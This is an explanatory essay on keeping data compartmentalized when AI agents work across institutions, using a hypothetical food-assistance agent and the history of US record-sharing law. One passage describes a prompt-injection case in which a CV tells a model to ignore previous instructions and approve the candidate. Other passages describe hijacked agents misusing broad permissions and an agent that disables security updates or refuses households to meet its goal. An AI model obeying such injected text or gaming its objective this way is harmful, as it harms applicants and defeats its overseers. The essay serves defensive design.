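# Data compartmentalization as a containment principle for AI agents working across institutions

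## What is data compartmentalization, and what is it meant to contain?

Data compartmentalization is the practice of keeping bodies of data apart so that no single person, program or AI agent can read or combine all of them. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than classification levels can alone. Two officers may both hold Top Secret clearance, yet one may be unable to open the other's files. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices use the same idea, and it has a new application now that institutions are connecting AI agents to their records.

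A silo is any body of data that other units cannot readily reach. Many silos arise by accident. For example, a clinic and a benefits office may have bought different software, one filing people by patient number and the other by case number, and never had the money to connect the two systems. A compartment is a silo that somebody keeps deliberately, with a rule about who may read the data and what may leave. The rule can rely on a statute that forbids disclosure, such as the Privacy Act of 1974 in the United States, on an encryption key that unauthorized readers do not hold, or on a separate custodian, another institution that stores the records and answers requests about them.

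An accidental silo protects people only while joining the files remains difficult, and software keeps making it easier. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance program, under federal rules. In New Mexico, automated scripts collect information from sources such as a client portal and enter it into the state's SNAP eligibility system, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025). This practice is not improper, but where only incompatibility kept two files apart, such a script ends the separation without anyone deciding to end it. To open a compartment lawfully, by contrast, somebody has to change a law, hand over a key or persuade a custodian, and other people can object.

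Compartments usually let some information through. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "complete isolation" for the extreme case, in which no information or control can pass between users. Most of the paper's examples are less strict. In one, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the whole passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a suitable manager. To illustrate a rule about what may leave a compartment, the paper describes a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but should not be able to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists.

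### Least privilege and three rules close to it

Least privilege is the rule that every person or program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. They argue that because no one knows how to build a system without flaws, permissions should be kept small to limit the damage from an accident or error. Small permissions also leave fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Least privilege is a form of containment, which means limiting the harm that a mistake, attack or abuse can do once it has happened.

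Need to know is the rule that access depends on a present task as well as on rank or clearance. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the military version as an instance of least privilege. In one of the definitions collected in *Need To Know*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the two terms express the same idea, with need to know applying to people and least privilege to processes. The terms are still worth distinguishing, because the US government's definition, in NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know*, makes need to know a decision by an authorized holder of information that a particular recipient requires it for official duties. Someone other than the recipient therefore judges the need for specific information. A tax examiner whose job covers a whole region may hold exactly the permissions the job requires and still have no need to know what her neighbour earned. Need to know also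 concerns only reading, whereas a privilege may be permission to alter a record, delete it or send it somewhere.

Separation of duties splits a task among people so that no one can carry out an abuse alone. For instance, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, calls for different staff to administer access and audits. Under USDA guidance for SNAP, staff from outside the state's merit system (the rules for hiring career public employees) may compare SNAP files with outside data and leave a note or an alert, but they may not change the case record or contact the household. A merit-system caseworker has to follow up. Separation of duties reduces what each job covers, unlike least privilege, which limits permissions to what the job needs.

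Purpose limitation applies to the data itself and restricts what it may be used for. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The agency can break this rule even when an employee has minimal permissions, is working on a current task and has her work countersigned, if it uses the file for a purpose that nobody mentioned when the household filled in the form.

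### Agents, tool calls and confused deputies

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a function and its inputs, such as a mailbox search and the phrase to look for. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then produces another call or a final answer. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent has to search, retrieve and write to disk, although the user didn't specify any of those calls.

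Any of these steps can carry data across a boundary. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) consider an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records on the organization's own machines or send them to a hosted service. Sending them would disclose them to another party, although the user asked only for a report. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The assistant may also hand the draft to a second agent for review. This is delegation, in which a person passes part of their authority to an agent, which may pass part of that authority to another agent.

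Prompt injection means placing text in something an agent reads so that the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply because it predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process reliably separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's document.

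A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler (a program that translates code) permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't need permission to write to that file because the compiler had it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler got its authority from both the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities,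 tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users could then direct the output only to files for which they could supply such a token.

David C argues that prompt injection belongs in this family, but with a difference that matters for containment. Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, whereas David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should expect some attacks to succeed and reduce the harm a successful one can do. The worst case is what an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. By that reasoning, an agent whose tools reach three databases could at worst do as much harm as an attacker with the same access to all three.

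### An agent that decides on food assistance

Suppose a state gives a hypothetical AI agent the job of deciding whether a household qualifies for SNAP, and connects it to tax, health and immigration records. USDA tells states that federal law requires merit-system employees to conduct the interviews and determine eligibility. The department is reviewing how that requirement fits with newer federal staffing guidance. Its memo *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials with other personnel but does not mention software. Some states are already bringing AI into the process. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes a tool that helps Michigan employees read cases line by line before benefits are paid. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net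 programs* (2026) reports that Florida's lawmakers put an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget.

All three record sets affect the answer. The standard USDA test caps a household's gross income at 130% of the poverty level and its net income, after deductions, at 100%. For a family of three in most states, the monthly limits are $2,960 gross, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* guide, and $2,277 net, according to USDA (2026). A family with a gross monthly income of $3,100 fails this test. But the Arkansas guide applies the gross limit only to households with no elderly or disabled member, so the same family passes the income test if one of the three counts as disabled and deductions bring net income down to $2,200. Immigration status also matters. The National Center for Children in Poverty (NCCP, 2026) lists tighter eligibility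 rules for immigrant and mixed-status families among the current changes to the program.

States have an honest reason to want these records. They will soon have to pay a share of benefit costs that depends on their error rates, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* attributes those errors largely to unintentional mistakes by caseworkers and households, or to faulty eligibility systems. A comparison with tax data would reveal some of those mistakes. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which presents advice from cyber agencies in five countries, recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving a SNAP agent all three record sets would plainly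 go against that advice.

### The four threats

An outside attacker might steal an account at the agency or upload a pay stub with hidden text addressed to the agent. If the agent can reach only tax records, a successful attack yields names, addresses and earnings, which are enough for identity fraud. With all three sets, the attacker can choose victims, such as people with steady wages and an insecure immigration status, who may be afraid to report extortion to the police. The agency may also be slow to detect the attack. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive permissions and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

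Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared systems is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. For example, a caseworker might use an agent to look up a former partner. She could learn his employer and pay from tax records. With health and immigration records as well, she could learn which clinic he attends and what she could threaten him with. If the agent uses its own broad permissions and ignores hers, she can get records she isn't allowed to see just by asking. The agent is then a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

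The agent can also do harm without anyone intending it, by making a mistake or pursuing the wrong goal. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. A SNAP agent told to reduce overpayments might learn to refuse households with untidy records, since a household that receives nothing cannot be overpaid. It would find many more untidy records with three sources of data than with tax data alone. Axios reports that a discrepancy as small as slightly different income figures on two aid applications can cause eligible people to lose their benefits. But separation can also cause errors, because an agent restricted to tax data would wrongly refuse the family of three with the disabled member. Nor would separating databases prevent harm from a bad formula, such as the algorithm Arkansas used to allot home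 care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that it cut hours for thousands of residents and that for over a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

Last, the institution itself may use the records for a new purpose. A government could draw up a list for immigration enforcement from files that families supplied in order to buy food. Immigration records alone might give it a person's status and old address, while the three sets together could add a current address, an employer and a place of treatment. Even one set can reveal part of another. For example, a tax return suggests something about immigration status if it is filed under a taxpayer number issued to people who cannot get a Social Security number. This is a case of inference, which means learning a protected fact by combining data that one was allowed to see.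 The harm can begin before any file moves if families stay away out of fear. NCCP lists the "chilling effects" of current enforcement among the pressures on the program.

Classical computer security offers little protection against this fourth threat, partly because of how it defines a violation. Saltzer and Schroeder call a release of information unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information. By that definition, an agency that controls its own files cannot violate security, whatever it does to the people described in them.

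A barrier that stops one threat may not stop another. If the agency encrypts its disks and keeps the key, a thief who steals a disk can't read it, but the caseworker's login still decrypts the files, and so does the agent's. A check that opens only the records of the household whose application is pending would stop most snooping and limit a hijacked agent to one family at a time, but the agency's managers could switch it off. A separate custodian that answers only whether income is below the limit leaves much less for a thief or a snoop to find. The agent can still misapply the answer, and the arrangement protects against the agency itself only while the custodian is free and willing to refuse a wider request.

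## Why were US federal records kept apart?

US federal records were at first kept apart by accident, because each agency collected what its own programs needed and stored it on its own punchcards and tapes. People started to defend this separation only after 1965, when a group of economists proposed to end it. The laws that came out of the dispute still govern which federal records a state's AI agent for food assistance could read.

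### The National Data Center

In April 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, reported on federal data. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the committee counted more than 600 major data sets at 20 statistical agencies, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for all of it, yet researchers often couldn't find out what existed. The committee wanted a national data center that would obtain the agencies' tapes, preserve them and supply results to scholars for a fee. To protect the people in the files, the center would release totals, or disguise individual records by leaving out details such as exact location.

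Edgar Dunn, whom the Bureau of the Budget hired to review the plan, thought gathering the tapes in one place would achieve little by itself. Researchers needed to connect records across files, and Dunn called this "record association" the "paramount need". To find out whether a job-training program raises wages, for instance, a researcher has to match trainees in one agency's file with earners in another's. A task force under Carl Kaysen also endorsed a center in October 1966, arguing that it would save money, apply uniform disclosure rules and spare people from answering the same questions for several agencies.

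The feature Dunn pointed to made the plan both valuable to statisticians and dangerous. Linking two files about the same person requires a name or number that appears in both. A center that could link files would therefore hold identifiable records, even if it published only totals.

Representative Cornelius Gallagher's subcommittee on the invasion of privacy held hearings in July 1966. Ruggles and Dunn testified, and Kraus reports that the plan's supporters could not explain how their center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Gallagher later listed five threats: errors in the data, distortions caused by faulty equipment, misuse by the center's staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of the confidentiality rules. He accepted that the Bureau of the Budget didn't intend to build dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center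 could turn into as the years roll by", as officials came under pressure to add more information. Time magazine wrote that Gallagher and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire".

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later described the committees' reasoning in *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986). Members agreed that scattered files were inefficient, but they believed Congress could oversee scattered, inefficient agencies and would find an efficient central store harder to check. This seems to be the strongest argument in the episode because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. By this reasoning, the inconvenience of separate files is a limit on the government that owns them.

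The Joint Economic Committee disagreed and supported a center in 1967. But in August 1968, Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the project until someone had worked out how to protect privacy. It also advised that any future center hold only aggregate data and belong to an independent commission, but the government never built a center.

A Senate survey begun in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files, including some on criminal histories and mental health. It concluded that some confidentiality rules meant little or went unenforced. The files stayed in separate places, but no general privacy law yet stopped one agency from giving another a data tape.

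### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) proposed such a law in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Its code of fair information practice banned secret record systems, let people see and correct their records, and required organizations to keep data reliable and guard against misuse. The most important rule for compartments let people stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The HEW committee shifted the argument from where the government should store records, which Gallagher had focused on, to what anyone could do with them, wherever they were stored.

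After Watergate, Congress turned the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which set a general rule against sharing records. The Senate's bill also included a permanent Federal Privacy Board with regulatory powers, but the House's did not. As a compromise, Congress created a study commission and gave oversight to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Because OMB is part of the President's executive office, the rule had no independent body to enforce it.

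The Act applies to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier, such as a Social Security number. A box of letters that staff search only by date does not qualify. The agency must publish a notice for each system in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, describing the records and their uses. It may not disclose a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the individual the record describes, unless an exception applies. OTA counted twelve exceptions in 1986, including disclosures to Congress, to the Census Bureau and for law enforcement.

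One exception, a version of need to know, lets an agency disclose a record to its own officers and employees who need it for their duties. This would not give the food-assistance agent access to federal files, because that agent works for a state. But suppose the Social Security Administration (SSA) ran its own agent to answer states' questions about earnings. An SSA employee handling a question about one household would need that household's record, and an agent acting for the employee should arguably be able to read the same record and no others. However, the exception refers to officers and employees, not software, so somebody would have to decide whose duties the agent was performing. The exception also allows wider sharing in larger agencies, because staff in different bureaus of a large department can qualify to read the same file.

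The state's agent would normally get access to the records through the other exception, "routine use". An agency may disclose a record without consent if the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record and it has published that use in the *Federal Register*. The SSA or an immigration agency could publish notice that it discloses records to states to check eligibility for food assistance. The agent could then make any number of queries without any household's consent. The agency that wants to share the records also makes the first judgment about whether the purposes are compatible.

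Agencies used this exception broadly. James Davidson, a former Senate lawyer, testified in 1983 that Congress had expected each agency to examine how the other intended to use the records, and then to invite comment on whether the exchange was proper. He said agencies instead assumed that the exception covered whatever they were already exchanging. Representative Glenn English complained at the same hearings that nobody seemed to ask anymore whether the Act prohibited a given use.

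The Act also doesn't cover some of the records the food-assistance agent would read. It binds federal agencies, so a state's own SNAP and Medicaid files depend on other laws for protection.

### A stricter rule for tax records

Before 1976, federal law described tax returns as public records but allowed inspection only under rules that the President approved. A President could therefore open them to another agency by order. In 1973, President Nixon let the Department of Agriculture inspect farmers' returns. The Watergate inquiries revealed that his aides had also sought tax information on political opponents. Congress responded by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code in the Tax Reform Act of 1976. Returns, and information taken from them, are now confidential unless the code provides an exception, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't create one by publishing a notice.

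The difference mattered in *Tierney v. Schweiker* (1983), which OTA describes. The SSA wanted tax data to check the income and assets of people receiving Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Congress had told the agency to verify eligibility and separately told the IRS to keep returns confidential. Judge Abner Mikva wrote that the 1976 law contained numerous exceptions, but that none covered the information the SSA wanted.

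The Deficit Reduction Act of 1984 required the IRS to disclose unearned income, such as interest, to the SSA and to state welfare agencies, for programs that included food stamps (now SNAP). The food-assistance agent could receive this tax information today only because Congress passed a statute allowing it. The same law forbade agencies to cut anyone's benefits before they had independently verified the data. These requirements gave people much more protection than a notice in the *Federal Register*, although OTA also observed that the list of exceptions to tax confidentiality had kept growing since 1976.

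### Project Match

Computer matching means comparing two sets of records by machine to find people who appear in both or whose entries conflict. A few states were matching welfare rolls against wage records in the early 1970s. The first major federal match was Project Match, which HEW Secretary Joseph Califano announced in November 1977. HEW compared the federal payroll with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash welfare program, to find government employees drawing benefits unlawfully. The comparison covered 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia.

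Government lawyers had trouble reconciling the plan with the three-year-old Privacy Act. The general counsel of the Civil Service Commission, which held the personnel records, objected that the government had not collected them to detect welfare abuse. The counsel added that nothing at that stage made it probable that any particular employee had broken the law. The Defense Department didn't want to release its tapes either.

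The Commission and the Defense Department both eventually agreed to share their data with HEW. The Commission reasoned that HEW could have obtained the data anyway under the Freedom of Information Act, and Defense declared a new routine use. States could hand over their welfare rolls because the Privacy Act didn't apply to states. When federal personnel officials asked whether employees should be told, the Justice Department said no, arguing that Project Match was a law enforcement program. Opponents replied that a criminal investigation was hardly a "routine use" of personnel files. Officials eventually found a legal justification for every transfer the project needed, though the justifications differed. OMB conceded that whether two purposes are compatible is "ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

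Many of the matches turned out not to involve a wrong payment. A "raw hit" is a pair of records that seem to belong to the same person. It does not prove that a payment was wrong, since many federal employees with low pay and several children could lawfully receive AFDC. Time reported that a pilot covering HEW's 6,000 employees in Washington produced 216 raw hits. Of these, 77 people were ineligible for welfare and 39 were receiving too much, so a little over half of the hits pointed to a wrong payment. A government document that the CIA has since released reported more than 1,700 raw hits for the District of Columbia as a whole, and warned that reviewers had to check each name before anyone took action.

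The full project checked 1.8 million civilian employees against the welfare rolls and had produced 26,334 hits when Time wrote about it. By March 1978, according to OTA, it had identified 7,100 employees as possibly ineligible. It had also produced more information than officials could follow up, so they couldn't establish how many of the 7,100 cases were valid.

### How fast matching grew, and whether it paid

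Califano called for more matching, and in 1979 Congress required states to match AFDC recipients against wage records. From 1981 the Reagan administration promoted matching through a council of inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and fraud inside federal agencies. OTA estimated that the number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Its survey found 110 matching programs, but its report gives two totals for the matches they carried out up to April 1985: 553 and about 700. OMB, which was supposed to oversee matching, received 56 reports of matching programs between 1979 and 1984.

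The inspectors general said that matching saved money. OTA found no firm evidence for this, and the figures it collected varied so widely that a general answer was hard to give. A match between the Office of Personnel Management and the SSA cost less than $150,000 and identified $9.1 million in overpayments. One between the IRS and the Labor Department cost about $1.15 million, mostly for staff to verify hits, and identified $103,000. Only three of the 37 agency units that took part in matching told OTA that they weighed costs against benefits beforehand.

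The best study that OTA found supported matching. David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf examined systems that compared welfare rolls with wage records in four places, and estimated benefits of $1.19 to $2.67 per dollar spent. They couldn't measure deterrence, so the true benefits may have been higher. But they had chosen systems with good data and committed supervisors, and they cautioned that matching might not pay elsewhere.

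The share of hits that were accurate varied just as widely, from 0.1% to 100%, according to what agencies told OTA. The Commerce Department compared 22,000 records to find employees who were collecting unemployment benefits. It got 98 hits, and about a tenth of them were accurate.

In 1982 Massachusetts checked welfare recipients against bank records and found about 600 people whose accounts seemed to exceed the limit. It sent about 160 of them notices ending their benefits. More than 110 of those notices were based on mistakes that no one caught before the notices went out. Some had a wrong Social Security number, and others counted money held in trust for burial costs. The mistakes about burial money are more instructive because the bank's records were accurate. That money didn't count toward the limit, but the bank had no reason to record that.

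The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, grew more cautious about matching as evidence came in. In 1982 it endorsed matching as a relatively cheap way to reduce wrong payments, provided that agencies respected privacy and due process. Its *Computer Matching* (1987) reported that there was no established method for weighing the costs and benefits of a match, and that agencies generally decided informally.

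### Kusserow against Shattuck

In June 1984 the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed two articles under the heading *Computer matching: should it be banned?*. Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, HEW's successor), argued for matching, and John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union argued against it.

Kusserow's first premise was that benefit programs were losing large sums. GAO had estimated, for example, that five welfare programs paid out about $867 million in error in fiscal year 1978–79 because recipients had not properly reported their income and assets. His second was that computers find such errors when people can't, since nobody can compare millions of files by hand. In 1983 he had already given the example of Project Spectre, which compared Social Security payments with Medicare's death records and had recovered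 about $7.5 million paid to dead people. His third was that agencies could manage the risk of mistakes. For a large match, he suggested, officials need check only a sample of the hits before taking corrective measures, with caution wherever they had doubts about an individual.

Shattuck pointed out that the police normally need some evidence against a particular person before they search that person's affairs, whereas a match searches everyone in a category, such as everyone on welfare, to produce the evidence. He argued that this resembles the general searches that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution was written to prevent, and that it reverses the presumption of innocence because a person who turns up as a hit has to explain the match. He thought the Privacy Act should have restrained matching, but that agencies had stretched "routine use" until it covered almost anything. He also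 doubted the claimed savings.

The courts gave Shattuck's constitutional argument little support. In 1975 a federal district court allowed a match between veterans' benefits and Social Security records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records a bank keeps about them, and OTA thought the same logic might extend to government files. Public opinion was mixed. In a 1979 survey, 87% of respondents thought the government was justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records, but large majorities in a 1983 poll called it a serious invasion of privacy for agencies to release the information they gathered.

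Kusserow's sampling proposal is the weakest part of the argument for matching. A sample can show how often matches are wrong, but not whether a particular family's match is wrong. If officials had sampled the Massachusetts notices, they would have found that most were mistaken, and they would have stopped. With an error rate of 5%, they might well have gone ahead, and one in twenty of the families who received notices would have lost their benefits by mistake.

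Shattuck's objection to searching categories of people also has a weakness. A household that applies for food assistance expects somebody to check what it earns, and an official who checks every applicant singles nobody out. The objection is stronger where agencies choose whom to search. OTA noted that agencies mostly matched records on welfare recipients and federal employees. They made little use of matching on government contractors, although a presidential commission had recommended it for checking contractors' bills.

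### The 1988 matching law

Congress chose to regulate computer matching through the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. Ortiz explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* that the 1988 act aimed to increase administrative control and oversight of matching. It addressed several of the complaints about Project Match and the matching in Massachusetts.

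Before a match, the agency that supplies the records and the one that receives them must sign a written agreement. It must state the purpose and legal authority, the records involved, the expected savings, and how the agencies will verify hits, protect the data and destroy it. An agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the agencies can renew it for another year.

Each participating federal agency must also have a data integrity board made up of its own senior officials, including the inspector general if the agency has one. The board must approve the agreement, and normally can't without a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to be cost-effective. It can waive the analysis under OMB's guidelines, and a match that a statute specifically requires doesn't need one the first time. If the board rejects the agreement, a party to it can appeal to the director of OMB.

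People whose records are matched receive a general notice when they apply for benefits, and periodically afterwards. If a match turns up something against them, the agency must verify the information independently, tell them what it found, and give them time to contest it before reducing or stopping a payment. They have 30 days if the program sets no response period. A 1990 amendment lets the board relax the verification step when the data only identify a person and show what the supplying agency paid them, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. Under these rules, Massachusetts could not have sent its notices based on a computer match alone.

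The food-assistance agent would come under the Act if it checked SNAP households against SSA earnings records or federal immigration records to decide who qualifies. The Act covers applicants as well as existing recipients, whereas OMB's 1982 guidelines had exempted checks on individual applicants. The duty to verify suits an AI agent fairly well because it applies to a hit whatever confidence the software assigns it. A person at the agency could still treat verification as a formality, and the law has no good way to prevent that.

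The Act leaves out a good deal:

- matches that produce only statistics, or that serve research and don't affect decisions about particular people
- matches by a law enforcement agency that is gathering evidence in an existing investigation of named people
- various matches for tax purposes
- matches for counterintelligence or security clearances
- most matches that an agency carries out entirely within its own records.

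In 2016 Congress also exempted matches by inspectors general, the officials who had promoted the technique in the first place.

The Act's largest gap is in its definition of a "matching program." Apart from comparisons of federal personnel and payroll files, the definition covers only matches that check eligibility or compliance in federal benefit programs, or that recover overpayments and debts. Comparing SNAP files with immigration records to decide whom to deport would therefore fall outside it. The Privacy Act's ordinary rule against disclosure, with its exceptions, would still apply to the federal records involved.

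Agencies produced the paperwork that the 1988 Act required, but GAO doubted that it did much good. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993), subtitled "Quality of Decisions and Supporting Analyses Little Affected by 1988 Act", identified 71 matching programs at 14 agencies, governed by 447 agreements, and examined 277 of the agreements in depth. Clarke (1995), in *Computer Matching by Government Agencies*, similarly judged that cost-benefit analysis had failed to control matching. Part of the reason may be that the boards' members work for the agency that wants the match, just as the officials who defined "routine use" did.

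The claimed savings still kept growing. An SSA official estimated that matches with a dozen other agencies and 4,000 jails saved one program about $675 million a year, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Data sharing saves money, threatens privacy* (2000). An electronic payments association told GAO that SSA's good experience with bank data was not typical, because other benefit programs had found that collecting the data from 20,000 financial institutions was not worth the cost. In January 2014 GAO published another review of the Act, subtitled "OMB and Selected Agencies Need to Ensure Consistent Implementation", according to The IT Law Wiki.

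## Did keeping records apart prevent abuse, and at what cost?

Abuses prevented by keeping records apart leave no trace, so nobody can count them directly. The best indirect evidence comes from cases in which a government removed a barrier after officials had already been asking for the data behind it. If they misused the data soon after gaining access, the barrier had probably been preventing misuse. Abuses that happened while a barrier was in place show its limits, since they were mostly committed by people it was designed to let through. Separation can also do harm, for example when an investigator can't get a fact that another office has on file.

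The evidence is biased toward abuses that someone recorded. The IRS could count the employees who snooped in the 1990s because a computer logged their searches, while some of the Census Bureau's wartime disclosures stayed hidden for more than sixty years. Comparing totals between cases therefore means little. It is more useful to ask whether separation or better checking by the people who used the data would have stopped the harm in each case.

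### The census and Japanese Americans

The US census comes closest to an experiment, because Congress lifted its legal protection in 1942 and let it return in 1947.

That protection was fairly new. In 1910 President Taft had promised that the census had nothing to do with taxation or "army or jury service". But *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that the law then protected only businesses' answers, and that during the First World War officials used individual answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted that his bureau regularly gave tax officials the ages of children to help them enforce a tax on firms using child labour. Congress extended the protection to individuals in 1929. The next year the Bureau refused to give another government office a list of women living in Rochester,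 New York, and the Attorney General backed the refusal.

By 1939 the Census Bureau had turned down so many requests from the FBI that the Justice Department drafted a law to open the records to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed it, and the administration dropped the idea early in 1940, partly because it feared that people would stop answering the census. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, the Roosevelt administration forced Austin to retire in 1941. Within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, began working to lift the ban on sharing records. A bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. Four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt asked for an executive order instead, and when that failed he had an amendment added to the Second War Powers Act. Section 1402, passed in March 1942, let the Commerce Secretary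 give census records to any agency that requested them in writing for use in the war.

For decades the Bureau denied that it had handed over anyone's name. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found proof that it had in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. On August 4, 1943, the Treasury Secretary had asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the Bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The Secret Service wanted the list because of a reported threat to President Roosevelt, but the man who had made the threat was already in a mental hospital (Los Angeles Times, 2007). The disclosure was legal under section 1402.

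These documents cover one city and don't establish whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. Seltzer argued that a week was too fast for a bureaucracy doing something for the first time, and the business records make that plausible. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine times that the Bureau or its parent department released confidential business data. They also found that agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after the President issued rules for using section 1402. They regard both figures as minimums because the archives are incomplete.

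The bureau that had refused the FBI before the war gave the Secret Service a list of names once section 1402 allowed it. This is good evidence that the legal barrier had prevented some disclosures, but much weaker evidence that it protected Japanese Americans from internment. The Bureau published its first tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it produced counts for small districts, and it later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the Army. Much of this help began before section 1402 became law.

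Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, call such small-area counts "mesodata", meaning statistics detailed enough to guide a field operation. With a count for each block, soldiers can tell where to look for people without having their names. The 1929 law protected individual answers but not these tables, so even an unbroken barrier would have let through the data that the Army used. A rule against releasing small-area tables would have hindered the Army more, though it probably wouldn't have stopped the internment.

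Not collecting a sensitive fact offers stronger protection than keeping it in a separate record, because no later official can release it. Before the war, the Netherlands had built a population register to follow each person "from cradle to grave". By early 1941 its head, J.L. Lentz, had adapted it to register Jews and Roma separately for the German occupiers. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Those countries differed in many other ways, but Seltzer and Anderson also compare groups within the Netherlands. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and their best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. After the war the Dutch government removed religion from the register.

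### The Nixon White House and tax files

A single agency, the IRS, held all the tax files that President Nixon's aides wanted. Evidence in the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), which staff compiled for the impeachment inquiry, suggests that the aides were often able to read a file but had less success getting the IRS to act against people.

In March 1970 Clark Mollenhoff, a White House lawyer, obtained an IRS report on the brother of George Wallace, the Alabama governor who had run for president against Nixon. Mollenhoff said he had given it only to Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman. About three weeks later, details of the tax investigation appeared in a newspaper column. Another aide, John Caulfield, had a source inside the IRS, Assistant Commissioner Vernon Acree. Caulfield testified that Acree gave him information about tax audits of the evangelist Billy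 Graham, the actor John Wayne and eight other entertainers. Caulfield also obtained a list of one campaign worker's charitable donations, which he used to question the man's loyalty because of his involvement in Jewish organizations.

On September 11, 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of staff and donors from the campaign of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent, and asked for investigations. Walters replied that this would be disastrous. He consulted Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters put the list in his safe. Congressional investigators later found no evidence of harassing audits against the 575 people on it, according to Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*. They also noted that Walters had never reported the pressure to the Justice Department.

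The IRS did not always resist political pressure. In the summer of 1972, its staff interviewed Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, after the White House aide John Ehrlichman kept asking about O'Brien's taxes. In 1973 a federal court ruled that the government had unlawfully denied a tax exemption to the Center on Corporate Responsibility, and inferred political interference. When the IRS did resist, it was largely because particular officials refused to comply. An earlier commissioner, Randolph Thrower, had resigned in 1971 after trying and failing to see Nixon about political influence on the agency.

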